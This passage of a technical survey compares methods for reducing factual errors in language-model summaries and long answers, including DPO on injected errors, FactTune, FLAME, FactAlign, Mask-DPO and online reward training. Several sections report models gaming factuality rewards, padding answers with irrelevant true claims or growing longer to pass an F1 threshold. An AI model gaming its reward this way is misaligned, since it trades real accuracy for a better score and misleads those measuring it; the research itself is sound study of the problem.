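| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.840 | 0.816 |

DPO did no better than fine-tuning on these new documents, and it led by at most 0.011 on held-out documents from FAVA itself. But the same injected errors improved all three models on the new documents when training used the position of each error. Models trained with a single label for the whole summary, which leaves out the position, scored below fine-tuning every time.

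Knowing the position of an error was not enough by itself, since a token-by-token version of DPO scored 0.806 with Qwen and 0.789 with Gemma, well below fine-tuning. The DPO comparison also has a weakness, because Huang, Carvalho and colleagues trained two of the three DPO models with a learning rate 200 times smaller than the one in TrueBrief, which may have changed those models very little.

In another experiment, they gave the tokens random labels. Llama and Gemma did much worse than with correct labels, but Qwen3 still improved on its released version. So a Qwen model can gain from training that contains no information about errors. TrueBrief used an older generation of Qwen, which may behave differently. Still, its comparisons with the fine-tuned copies are more reliable than those with the released models.

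### Model size or room to improve

In TrueBrief, larger models gain less, but they also start with higher scores. Ye and colleagues' results help separate the effect of model size from that of the starting score, because the smallest models did not always gain the most.

| Model | Parameters | XSum: start | XSum: gain | TL;DR: start | TL;DR: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.4 billion | 61.9 | 24.7 | 84.9 | 9.3 |
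| LLaMA 3.2 | 3 billion | 86.1 | 2.6 | 91.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 59.7 | 16.1 | 89.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 7 billion | 82.5 | 0.7 | 89.1 | 1.8 |

The scores are AlignScores. TL;DR is a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. GPT-J has twice as many parameters as LLaMA 3.2 but gained six times as much on XSum, where it started 26 points lower. DeepSeek gained less than expected from its starting score. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because it reasons in writing before it summarizes, and they applied their metrics only to the summary.

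Huang, Yan and colleagues' ratings also support this. On XSum, unlikelihood training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's rating by 0.23 and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 0.12, but the larger model started much closer to the top rating of 5. Training closed 28 percent of the larger model's gap to 5 and 20 percent of the smaller model's. The corresponding figures were 24 and 19 percent on CNN/DailyMail, and 40 and 14 percent on chats.

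Size alone therefore does not seem to stop a model from learning from negative examples. A model that makes few errors has less to correct, and a metric near its ceiling cannot show much of the improvement. Lakara and colleagues note that the effect of their method on very large models has not been explored, so it would be unwise to infer from the trend in TrueBrief that the method would or would not help current frontier systems.

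### The baseline matters as much as the method

Comparing a DPO-trained model only with the released model overstates how much the false summaries help, because preference pairs also contain correct summaries. DPO raised the balanced score of TrueBrief's 7-billion-parameter model from 0.80 to 0.86, but fine-tuning on correct summaries alone raised it to 0.85. Without the fine-tuned model for comparison, the false summaries would appear to have added 0.06 instead of 0.01. Ye and colleagues compared their trained LLaMA and DeepSeek models only with the released versions, so their results don't separate the effect of the false summaries from that of the correct ones.

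A fine-tuned model can also be too weak a baseline. GPT-J, which had been trained on XSum's reference summaries, scored 59.7, while the released LLaMA, which had not, scored 86.1. Unsupported content in those references probably explains part of the gap. When preference training improves on a fine-tuned model, it may therefore be correcting problems that the fine-tuning caused.

Choi and colleagues included two more baselines that show this. In one, they continued fine-tuning on reference summaries, using the same documents as in the preference training. In the other, they fine-tuned on the chosen beam-search summaries and ignored the rejected ones. The table gives AlignScores for summaries generated with beam search.

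| Model and dataset | Fine-tuned | More references | Chosen summaries only | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, TL;DR | 89.21 | 87.29 | 89.90 | 91.61 |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | 87.85 | 86.66 | 83.96 | 92.12 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, TL;DR | 84.92 | 87.93 | 81.10 | 85.33 |
| GPT-J, XSum | 64.01 | 62.47 | 66.42 | 65.26 |
| Mistral 7B, XSum | 66.31 | 64.99 | 63.74 | 68.58 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, XSum | 65.80 | 67.20 | 46.96 | 67.31 |

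Preference training beat the first fine-tuned model in all six rows. It lost to the best of the three baselines in two rows and beat it by only 0.11 points in another. Only Mistral improved by more than two points over every baseline, and it did so on both datasets. More training on the reference summaries lowered the score in four rows, so even a baseline trained on the same documents can be easy to beat.

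A fairer baseline is a model fine-tuned on summaries that a checker has found faithful, because it also has good examples to imitate, which leaves the negatives as the main difference. Huang, Yan and colleagues used this baseline, and their gains on models with up to 8 billion parameters are the clearest sign in these studies that negatives can help a large model. However, their negatives were sampled rather than injected errors, and GPT-4o had marked the exact words to avoid.

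The evidence for injected errors is less favorable. Lakara and colleagues found that DPO made summaries no more faithful than fine-tuning did in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Huang, Carvalho and colleagues found almost no gain in models with 4 to 8 billion. Both groups scored their summaries automatically, and people might see a difference that the scores don't reflect, as Cao and Wang's judges did with BART.

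## How does training on sampled and fact-checked answers work?

Researchers can have a model answer the same question several times, check the facts in each answer, and train the model to prefer its more accurate answers. The errors come from the model's own answers, so researchers don't have to write them into correct text. They have used this approach mainly for long answers that a model writes from memory, such as biographies. These answers have no source document to be faithful to, so the training aims at factuality. Its success depends on how well the checker separates true claims from false ones.

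### From four answers to five training pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure, called FactTune, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It has six steps:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt, ten for a biography and six for a medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 breaks each answer into atomic claims.
3. A checker scores each claim, using either Wikipedia or the confidence of a language model.
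4. The average over the claims becomes the answer's score.
5. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen text. Ties drop out.
6. The model learns from all the sampled answers by ordinary fine-tuning, and then from the pairs by DPO.

In the Wikipedia version, a small fact-checking model tests whether the relevant article supports each claim. The confidence version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns a claim such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the open model Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. If the most common answer is "cello" and it appears 15 times, the claim scores 0.75.

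Tian and colleagues describe the score as the size of the largest group of replies, whether or not that group agrees with the claim. An answer that said his instrument was the flute would therefore also score 0.75 on this point. The method favors answers about subjects on which the model's replies are consistent, and consistency is only an indirect sign that an answer is right.

To illustrate the pairs with an invented example, suppose the Harwick swimming pool had a Wikipedia article and a model wrote four short histories of the pool. Every unsupported claim in this example is false.

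| Answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Four answers make six pairs, but B and C tie, which leaves five:

| Chosen | Rejected | False claims in the chosen answer | True claims in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 8 |
| A | C | 1 | 4 |
| A | D | 1 | 5 |
| B | D | 2 | 5 |
| C | D | 1 | 5 |

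B is the rejected answer in the first pair, although eight of its ten claims are true. Over all five pairs, the rejected answers contain 45 claims, counting repeats, and 27 of them are true. If A and B both give the opening date in similar words, the effects of training on that date partly cancel. But a true detail that only B mentions, such as a diving board, loses probability along with B's errors. In the fourth pair, B is the preferred answer, so DPO also favors its two false claims.

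The large number of pairs may average out some of this noise. Ten answers per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the biography training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs. The 900 medical questions, with six answers each, yielded up to 13,500.

### What FactTune achieved in 2023

Tian and colleagues tested the method with prompts about 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

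| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all sampled answers | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| FactTune, confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Training with Wikipedia scoring raised the fine-tuned model's share of correct claims from 70 to 90 percent in biographies and from 64 to 78 percent in medical answers. Confidence scoring also reduced this model's errors, but it was less reliable with the older Llama-1, whose errors in medical answers rose slightly, from 6.31 to 6.88, as the answers grew longer.

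Tian and colleagues used the same kind of automatic Wikipedia check to score answers for training and to measure the results, so they also paid people to count errors in Llama-1's answers. By the human count, accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent in biographies and from 66 to 84 percent in medical answers. The people worked from the same Wikipedia articles as the automatic checker, but their counts make it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting the checker's mistakes.

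The training also changed the answers' style. GPT-4 judged the Llama-1 answers less conversational after training in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues' main comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on only the best answers, so we cannot tell how much the rejected answers contributed.

### Why more accurate training text can cause more errors

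A model with access to documents writes more accurate answers than one working from memory, so its answers could serve as the chosen text in training. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with biographies by Llama-2-7B. Retrieved passages raised the model's factual precision from 39.1 to 55.4 percent. The table shows the results of training the model on these more accurate biographies and then testing it without passages.

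| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning on biographies written with passages | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, its own better biographies over its own worse ones | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, biographies written with passages over its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

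Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that the retrieved passages contained facts the model had not already learned. Suppose a training biography gives an obscure painter's birthplace as Leeds. Training makes "Leeds" more likely in that sentence, but the model has learned nothing else that connects the painter with the city. It can apply the habit of naming a birthplace to other people, including those whose birthplace it has never learned.

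*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also supports this explanation, citing studies by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on new knowledge may encourage hallucination.

Unknown facts may be only part of the cause of the large drop under DPO. The chosen and rejected biographies came from different prompts, so they could also differ in style and detail, and the model could lower its loss by learning those differences. Gu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave Llama-3.1-8B a reference document for the chosen answers only. The model learned to write much more, and across their test questions the number of correct sentences rose from 461 to 877 while the number of incorrect ones rose from 476 to 1,347. They suspect the mismatch between the prompts was the cause.

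Self-sampled pairs avoid the mismatch because the same model generates both answers from the same prompt. They should also contain fewer unfamiliar facts. If the model has learned the painter's birthplace, most of its answers will state it correctly. If it has not, the answers that name a city will name different ones, and the checker will tend to score answers that omit the birthplace higher.

But a model can also guess correctly. If one answer in ten correctly gives "Leeds" by chance, a Wikipedia check rewards it, and the training may again encourage guessing. Confidence scoring would give that claim a low score because the model's answers vary, but it would reward a misconception that the model repeats every time.

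### FLAME: factuality alongside helpfulness

Training a chat model to follow instructions can itself add errors, as Lin and colleagues found with Llama-2-70B. The pretrained model, given five example biographies, averaged 13.5 incorrect claims per biography it wrote. Fine-tuning on human-written answers to general instructions raised the average to 26.8, and DPO for helpfulness then raised it to 35.0.

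FLAME changes both training stages. The fine-tuned model first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. It counts "Please give me a brief history of coffee" as factual, but not a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For factual instructions, the pretrained model writes the answers used for fine-tuning, guided by five human-written examples. For the rest, FLAME keeps the human-written answers, which teach the model to follow instructions.

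In the DPO stage, FLAME builds one set of preference pairs for helpfulness and another for factuality. The fine-tuned model rates the helpfulness of answers to all instructions. For factual instructions, a fact-checker also scores the answers, and those with the highest and lowest factual precision form a pair. Lin and colleagues discard this pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness, so that training for factuality does not also make the model less helpful.

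The win rate in the table is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to general instructions over those of the model trained only for helpfulness.

| Llama-2-70B | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 27.1 |
| Then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Or DPO for factuality | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 | 40.8 |
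| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

FLAME made fewer errors than the model trained for helpfulness and was about as helpful. The pretrained model, given five examples, was still more precise than FLAME, at 53.1 percent, but it gave only 15.3 correct claims per biography. FLAME therefore seems to prevent some, but not all, of the errors that chat training adds.

### Labels for single sentences

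FactTune and FLAME treat each answer as a whole, so they penalize true sentences in rejected answers. FactAlign and Mask-DPO reduce this problem by using the checker's verdicts on individual sentences.

Huang and Chen base FactAlign on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each text and no pairs. With *r* as the log-ratio of a text's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, the loss is:

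> good text: λ − λ σ(β(r − z₀))
>
> bad text: λ − λ σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here *z*₀ is a baseline that measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference overall, and λ is the text's weight. The loss falls when good texts rise above the baseline and bad ones fall below it. Since texts don't need to be paired, the method can treat a single sentence as the text, with the prompt and earlier sentences as its context. FactAlign labels a sentence good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims.

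FactAlign also labels whole answers, in a way that favors longer ones. It combines factual precision with a recall score, which is the number of supported claims divided by 100 and capped at 1. It labels an answer good if the harmonic mean of the two (F1) exceeds 0.75. An answer with 54 supported claims out of 60 has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.54, so its F1 is 0.68 and it is labeled bad. An answer with 90 supported claims out of 120 has an F1 of 0.82 and is labeled good, although it contains 30 unsupported claims and the first answer contains only 6.

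The results match this incentive. After training, the small open model Gemma-2B averaged 135.1 claims per answer, up from 66.8. Its F1 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but its precision only from 77.4 to 79.6. By these averages, unsupported claims increased from about 15 to 28 per answer. LLaMA-3-8B, which already wrote long answers, gained more in precision, from 71.9 to 78.5.

Part of FactAlign's gain came from repeating the procedure. After each round of training, the model wrote new answers for the checker to label. Gemma's F1 rose from 77.1 after one round to 86.5 after three. After one round without the sentence labels, it was only 73.1. Huang and Chen found that further passes over the same answers made the model worse, which suggests that old samples soon stop representing what the model would write.

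Mask-DPO keeps the pairs but trains only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. If each sentence in the Harwick example held one claim, plain DPO would train on all 20 sentences in A and B, while Mask-DPO would train on only the nine correct sentences in A and the two incorrect ones in B. The ignored sentences remain in the text, so they still affect the probabilities of the sentences that follow.

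Gu and colleagues labelled sentences with ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on 177 questions about new topics. They scored the answers with FActScore and with ANAH-v2, which gives the share of correct sentences.

| Training | Scored by ANAH-v2 | Scored by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| FactTune, with FActScore's labels | 56.8 | 22.7 |
| Plain DPO, with ANAH-v2's labels | 68.4 | 23.4 |
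| Mask-DPO, with ANAH-v2's labels | 77.5 | 25.6 |

Masking raised scores by 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and 2.1 on FActScore. Replacing FActScore's labels added 11.6 points on ANAH-v2 but only 0.8 on FActScore, so some of the gain on ANAH-v2 may reflect that checker's own judgements. On biographies, which the training did not cover, FActScore precision rose from 30.3 to 39.4 percent, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

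With a fixed amount of training data, covering more topics worked better than asking more questions about each. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0, compared with 65.0 for three questions on each of 894 topics. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on one topic improves answers about related ones.

They also claim that the training changed the model's knowledge, not just the likelihood of answers it could already give. They base this on the trained model staying ahead when ANAH-v2 picked the best of many answers from each model. But its lead shrank from 22.9 points with one answer to 13.1 with 256. The untrained model also scored 73.4 with the best of 16 answers, slightly above the trained model's 70.7 with one. Much of the improvement could therefore come from making good answers more frequent.

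### Rewards during training

Online reinforcement learning takes FactAlign's repeated sampling further, by having the model write new answers at every training step. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B to reason in writing before it answers. For a complete answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is:

> F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ J

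The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The extra 1 in the first term avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also favors longer answers. An answer with a single claim scores 0.50 on this term if the claim is correct, while an answer with 50 claims scores 0.98 if all are correct.

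The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others. Using only the first term, the four Harwick answers would compare as follows:

| Answer | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.73 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.45 | −0.21 |

Training now makes B slightly more likely, instead of using it as the chosen text in one pair and the rejected text in another. B now scores higher than C because it contains more claims. The reward applies to the whole answer, so B's two false claims also become more likely.

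The main reported model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, with win rates against the untrained model.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Online, precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online, precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

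The main model has almost the same precision as the DPO model, but its win rate in judged comparisons is 16.6 points higher. Online training does not explain all of this gap, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision, with a limit on the difference in length, and did not use the judge. The online model trained for precision alone is a fairer comparison, and its win rate is 5.7 points higher than the DPO model's.

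Adding the detail term without the judge produced the highest precision but a low win rate. The model learned to pad its answers with true statements of little relevance. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was, and the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do most of the fact-checking before training begins. The pretrained model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims in those answers with Wikipedia. Supported claims go onto a checklist for that question. The researchers also use both supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

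During training, the reward combines three scores:

- Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly.
- Precision is the share of correct statements among the checklist items that the answer addresses.
- Truthfulness is the small model's average score for all the answer's claims, including those not on the checklist.

If the checklist has eight facts and an answer gets five right, contradicts one and omits two, recall is 0.63 and precision is 0.83. The training is meant to make the model's answers include more of the facts it has already learned without going beyond them. The checklist contains only facts that appear in the model's eight sampled answers, so the method does not deliberately teach new facts.

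With Qwen2.5-14B, this raised FActScore on biographies from 46.8 to 61.2 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for online training with FActScore as the factual reward. Recall on the LongFact benchmark rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The parts of the reward usefully counterbalanced each other. Rewarding truthfulness alone raised FActScore to 69.6 percent, but judges then preferred the model's LongFact answers to the original ones only 36.8 percent of the time. Rewarding recall and precision without truthfulness left FActScore at 48.8 percent.

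The method's advantage depends on the starting model. When Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned reasoning model, rewarding FActScore directly produced a higher FActScore than their method (57.6 versus 55.7 percent) but much lower recall on LongFact (0.41 versus 0.67).

### What the checking costs

Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography, and Tian and colleagues estimate that annotating 505 of them costs about $2,000. At that rate, checking FactTune's 2,960 training biographies by hand would have cost nearly $12,000. Automatic checkers are cheaper, but online training requires checking every new answer.

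Li and colleagues ran the operations one at a time and measured the average cost per answer. VeriScore is a checker that extracts only verifiable claims and looks them up on the web.

| Checker | Time | Searches | Words read, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 seconds | 52 | 55,666 |
| VeriScore | 235 seconds | 33 | 335,910 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 57 seconds | 0 | 1,458 |

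Running operations in parallel cut these times to about 11, 11 and 2 seconds. Chen and colleagues used a similar approach to get VeriScore below 5 seconds, but needed 32 high-end processors for the checking and another 40 for training the model and generating answers.

The checklist method takes 20 hours of preparation. After that, computing the rewards takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. If the preparation and training used the same hardware, the time saved would make up for those 20 hours after about 78 steps. Later runs could reuse the checklists.

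### Errors that the checker misses

A true claim can be rejected when the checker's evidence is incomplete. FactAlign used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, so a correct statement about an event in 2022 would usually count as unsupported. Training on such labels discourages the model from making true statements about recent or obscure subjects.

Breaking an answer into claims can also hide errors in how the claims relate. If an answer wrongly says Reeve proposed the closure before the engineers estimated the repair costs, a checker may extract "engineers estimated the repair costs" and "Reeve proposed the closure", find support for both, and miss that the order is wrong.

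*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that common checkers also credit supported claims that do not answer the prompt. In a shorter rerun of Chen and colleagues' training, 36 percent of biographies contained such claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points across the methods that wrote long answers. The paper's attempts to reproduce FLAME, FactAlign and Chen and colleagues' method did not fully match the published results.

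Asking a model to decide what needs checking can introduce errors. Lin and colleagues tried to exclude sentences such as "Of course", which contain nothing to verify, from the factual score. Factual precision on biographies fell from 45.0 to 42.9 percent, probably because the model that picked out the factual sentences made too many mistakes.

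## Do injected errors resemble the errors models make?

Injected errors can differ from a model's own errors in type, probability and subtlety. They differ in type if, for instance, every injected error is a swapped name but the model mostly invents details. They differ in probability if an editing rule produces errors that the model would almost never write. They differ in subtlety if a reader must compare the text with the source more closely to notice one kind of error than the other.

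An injected error can be hard to notice and still be unlike the errors models make. In "Councillor Owen Pike proposed closing the pool", the swapped name is hard to notice without the Harwick passage. But a good summarizer would probably not make that mistake, since the passage states plainly who proposed the closure. It might more easily write "The council could not afford to repair the pool", although the passage gives only the cost of the repairs, not the state of the council's finances.

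Most of the evidence comes from detectors, which classify whether a text agrees with its source, and some comes from correctors, which edit finished summaries. Neither kind of evidence directly shows what a summarizer would learn if it were trained with the same errors as negative examples.

### The mix of errors in news summaries

Goyal and Durrett compared real and synthetic errors by type in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They sorted errors by the part of the sentence that was wrong:

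- Entity errors are wrong names, quantities or dates. In their example, "Paul Telstra" merges a lawyer called Paul Anastassiou with the phone company Telstra.
- Event errors are wrong claims about what happened or who did it, such as crediting the lawyer with something that Apple did.
- Noun-phrase errors are wrong descriptions of other things, such as an invented adjective.
- Other errors include repeated words and ungrammatical text.

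Each of the first three categories has an intrinsic and an extrinsic version. Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 of BART's XSum summaries and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten models. They also labelled synthetic errors from FactCC's rules and from the tenth-best paraphrases described earlier.

On XSum, 60 percent of BART's errors were extrinsic. The intrinsic errors came largely from wrongly combining information from different parts of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14 percent of the summaries contained an error, and most errors were intrinsic. The typical cause was shortening or merging sentences. For example, one summary described two boys from Delaware as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there.

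The synthetic errors matched neither dataset. FactCC's rules produced some intrinsic event errors, but almost all came from swapped pronouns, not from merged sentences.

The real mix of errors is uncertain because annotators disagree about it. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and translated the error labels of four of them into one scheme. BART's XSum summaries had more intrinsic errors according to Goyal and Durrett's labels, but more extrinsic ones according to Cao and Wang's. Two other datasets covered the same XSum summaries but had very different mixes of errors. For 100 summaries, two datasets had opposite labels for whether the summary contained an error.

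The broad contrast between the two news collections is more reliable than the details on which annotators disagreed. After pooling the labels, Tang and colleagues found that about 70 percent of errors on XSum were extrinsic, compared with about half on CNN/DailyMail. Negatives designed for one collection would therefore have the wrong mix of errors for the other.

### Detectors trained on synthetic errors

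Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on the synthetic errors and tested them on summaries that people had labelled. The table gives the accuracy of a detector that checks each pair of grammatically linked words separately. Guessing would score 50.

| Training errors | CNN/DailyMail: synthetic test | CNN/DailyMail: real summaries | XSum: synthetic test | XSum: real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
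| FactCC's rules | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |

The detector recognized the synthetic errors almost perfectly, but on real XSum summaries it did little better than guessing. With further training, its accuracy on synthetic CNN/DailyMail examples rose steadily, while its accuracy on real ones fluctuated.

Unrealistic errors may not explain the whole failure on XSum. Both methods treat reference summaries as correct, so on XSum the detector learns to accept the kind of unsupported detail it should catch. The CNN/DailyMail references are more reliable, so the drop of 19 to 25 points there is better evidence that the injected errors differed from the errors models make.

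Training the same detector on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries raised its accuracy on XSum to 78.7. But the best detector trained on those labels reached only 55.9 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 76.7 for a detector trained on errors injected by FactCC's rules. So real errors from XSum were worse training data for CNN/DailyMail than injected errors were.

### Correctors that learned only the swaps

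An earlier experiment shows that choosing common error types is not enough. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) examined 100 model-written summaries and found that wrong names, numbers, dates and pronouns were the most common errors. They injected these four kinds of error into CNN/DailyMail reference summaries and trained BART to restore the original text.

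On new artificial errors, the corrector restored 62 percent of the summaries word for word. Among 62 real summaries with errors, it changed 19 and corrected only 11, or 18 percent. The true gap is probably wider, because corrections of artificial errors had to match the original exactly, while any consistent correction counted for real summaries. The corrector also introduced errors into 5 of 441 correct summaries.

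A real error can involve a wrong number without being a simple number swap, as one of the corrector's failures shows. An article reported that an attack had killed 147 people, 142 of them students, and that 19 of the injured were in critical condition. The summary said that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". The summarizer had merged two facts, so fixing the sentence required changing 147 to 19 and removing the mention of students. The corrector changed only the number, so the new sentence said that 19 people, including 142 students, were in critical condition.

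*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing* (2022) reports a similar problem with a corrector trained on rule-based errors. Its edits to BART's summaries lowered their FactCC scores, especially on XSum. The paper's own corrector, which uses a language model to fill in blanked-out text, raised them. FactCC has weaknesses as a detector, but the result agrees with the human checks by Cao and colleagues.

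### Errors became harder to notice

As summarizers improved, they made fewer obvious errors, such as repeating text. Tang and colleagues measured how this affected detectors by grouping summaries by the system that wrote them. In the table, "older" means systems from before the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and "newer" means BART, PEGASUS and T5. The scores are accuracies, and guessing would again score 50.

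| Detector | CNN/DailyMail: older | CNN/DailyMail: newer | XSum: older | XSum: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

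All five did worse on newer CNN/DailyMail summaries, and the average drop across all the detectors tested was about 10 points. On XSum, scores changed little or rose slightly. The CNN/DailyMail drop shows that negatives modelled on the mistakes of one generation of summarizers can become too easy to prepare detectors for the mistakes of the next. It does not show that injection failed, because most of these detectors did not learn from injected errors.

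The detectors in the table other than ChatGPT also caught a larger share of extrinsic noun-phrase errors than intrinsic ones on CNN/DailyMail. QAFactEval caught 79 percent of the extrinsic errors and 56 percent of the intrinsic ones, probably because invented details don't appear in the article. The pattern was less consistent on XSum.

### What current models get wrong

Recent lists of error types include many that the older rules could not imitate. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses ten types for summaries of financial texts, and FactCC's rules cover only three of them: swapped entities, wrong numbers and reversed negation. Four of the others look like this in invented summaries of the Harwick passage:

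| Kind of error | Summary sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalization | The council was united in closing the pool. | Pike voted against it. |
| Dropped qualifier | Repairing the pool cost £400,000. | The figure was an estimate. |
| Unsupported inference | The council could not afford the repairs. | The passage does not mention its finances. |
| Merged claims | Dana Reeve put the cost of repairs at £400,000. | The engineers gave the figure. |

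Some types of error are specific to summaries of conversations. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which uses full-time annotators to label language-model summaries of conversations, includes attributing a statement to the wrong speaker and linking the wrong items together. Newer injection methods also change more than names. *InFi-Check* (2026) creates errors by merging sentences or reversing the logical relationship between events. These types are closer to real errors, but a model might not write these particular ones.

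It is harder to say how often current models make each kind of error. Some recent figures come from Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, who combined 6,461 examples from six human-annotated datasets. They asked GPT-5-mini to find the unsupported passages, and it at least partly found 7,542 of the 10,066 that people had marked. Another model, GPT-5.4, then sorted the 2,524 that it had missed:

| Reason for the miss | Share |
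|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

These shares describe only the errors that GPT-5-mini missed, so swapped names could be common in what models write and still rare in the table if GPT-5-mini catches nearly all of them. Nearly two-fifths of the examples come from a dataset written mostly by systems older than today's language models. No person checked how GPT-5.4 sorted the errors.

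If we exclude the wrong labels, overgeneralization accounts for about 39 percent of the misses, unsupported detail for 31 percent, and misattribution, the category closest to an entity swap, for about 19 percent. Negatives made only by swapping names would therefore train a model on few of the errors that a capable detector most often misses.

### How likely the model finds the error

The preference-training calculations showed that a model gains little from rejecting an error it would almost never write. Injected errors may or may not be that unlikely, and the direct evidence is old.

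Cao and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kumar and Cheung, who found that summarizers often assigned altered, false summaries a higher probability than the human-written references. So at least some injected errors were plausible under those models. But the models were scoring versions of human-written text rather than generating their own summaries. A summarizer may assign a higher probability to the wrong name than the right one halfway through a reference sentence, yet never generate a sentence that begins that way.

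Before training, researchers can measure how closely injected errors resemble their model's own errors by computing the probability the model assigns to each false word in context. Qiu and colleagues checked their edits using perplexity under a different model, but this cannot replace the test because an error that is likely under one model may be unlikely under another.

### Synthetic data that trains good detectors

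Some detectors trained mainly on synthetic data work well on real errors. Their training data, unlike that of the earlier detectors, is made by changing the evidence rather than the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes two ways to do this, both using GPT-4.

One starts from a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the fact that Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool, an invented pair might be:

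- "Tuesday's only motion was to close the pool."
- "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed Tuesday's only motion."

GPT-4 then writes one document that contains both sentences and supports the claim, and another that leaves one sentence out. It also checks that the remaining information no longer supports the fact. Both examples use the same claim, so the detector cannot infer the label from the claim's wording. To reject the claim, it has to detect that the second document omits what the motion was.

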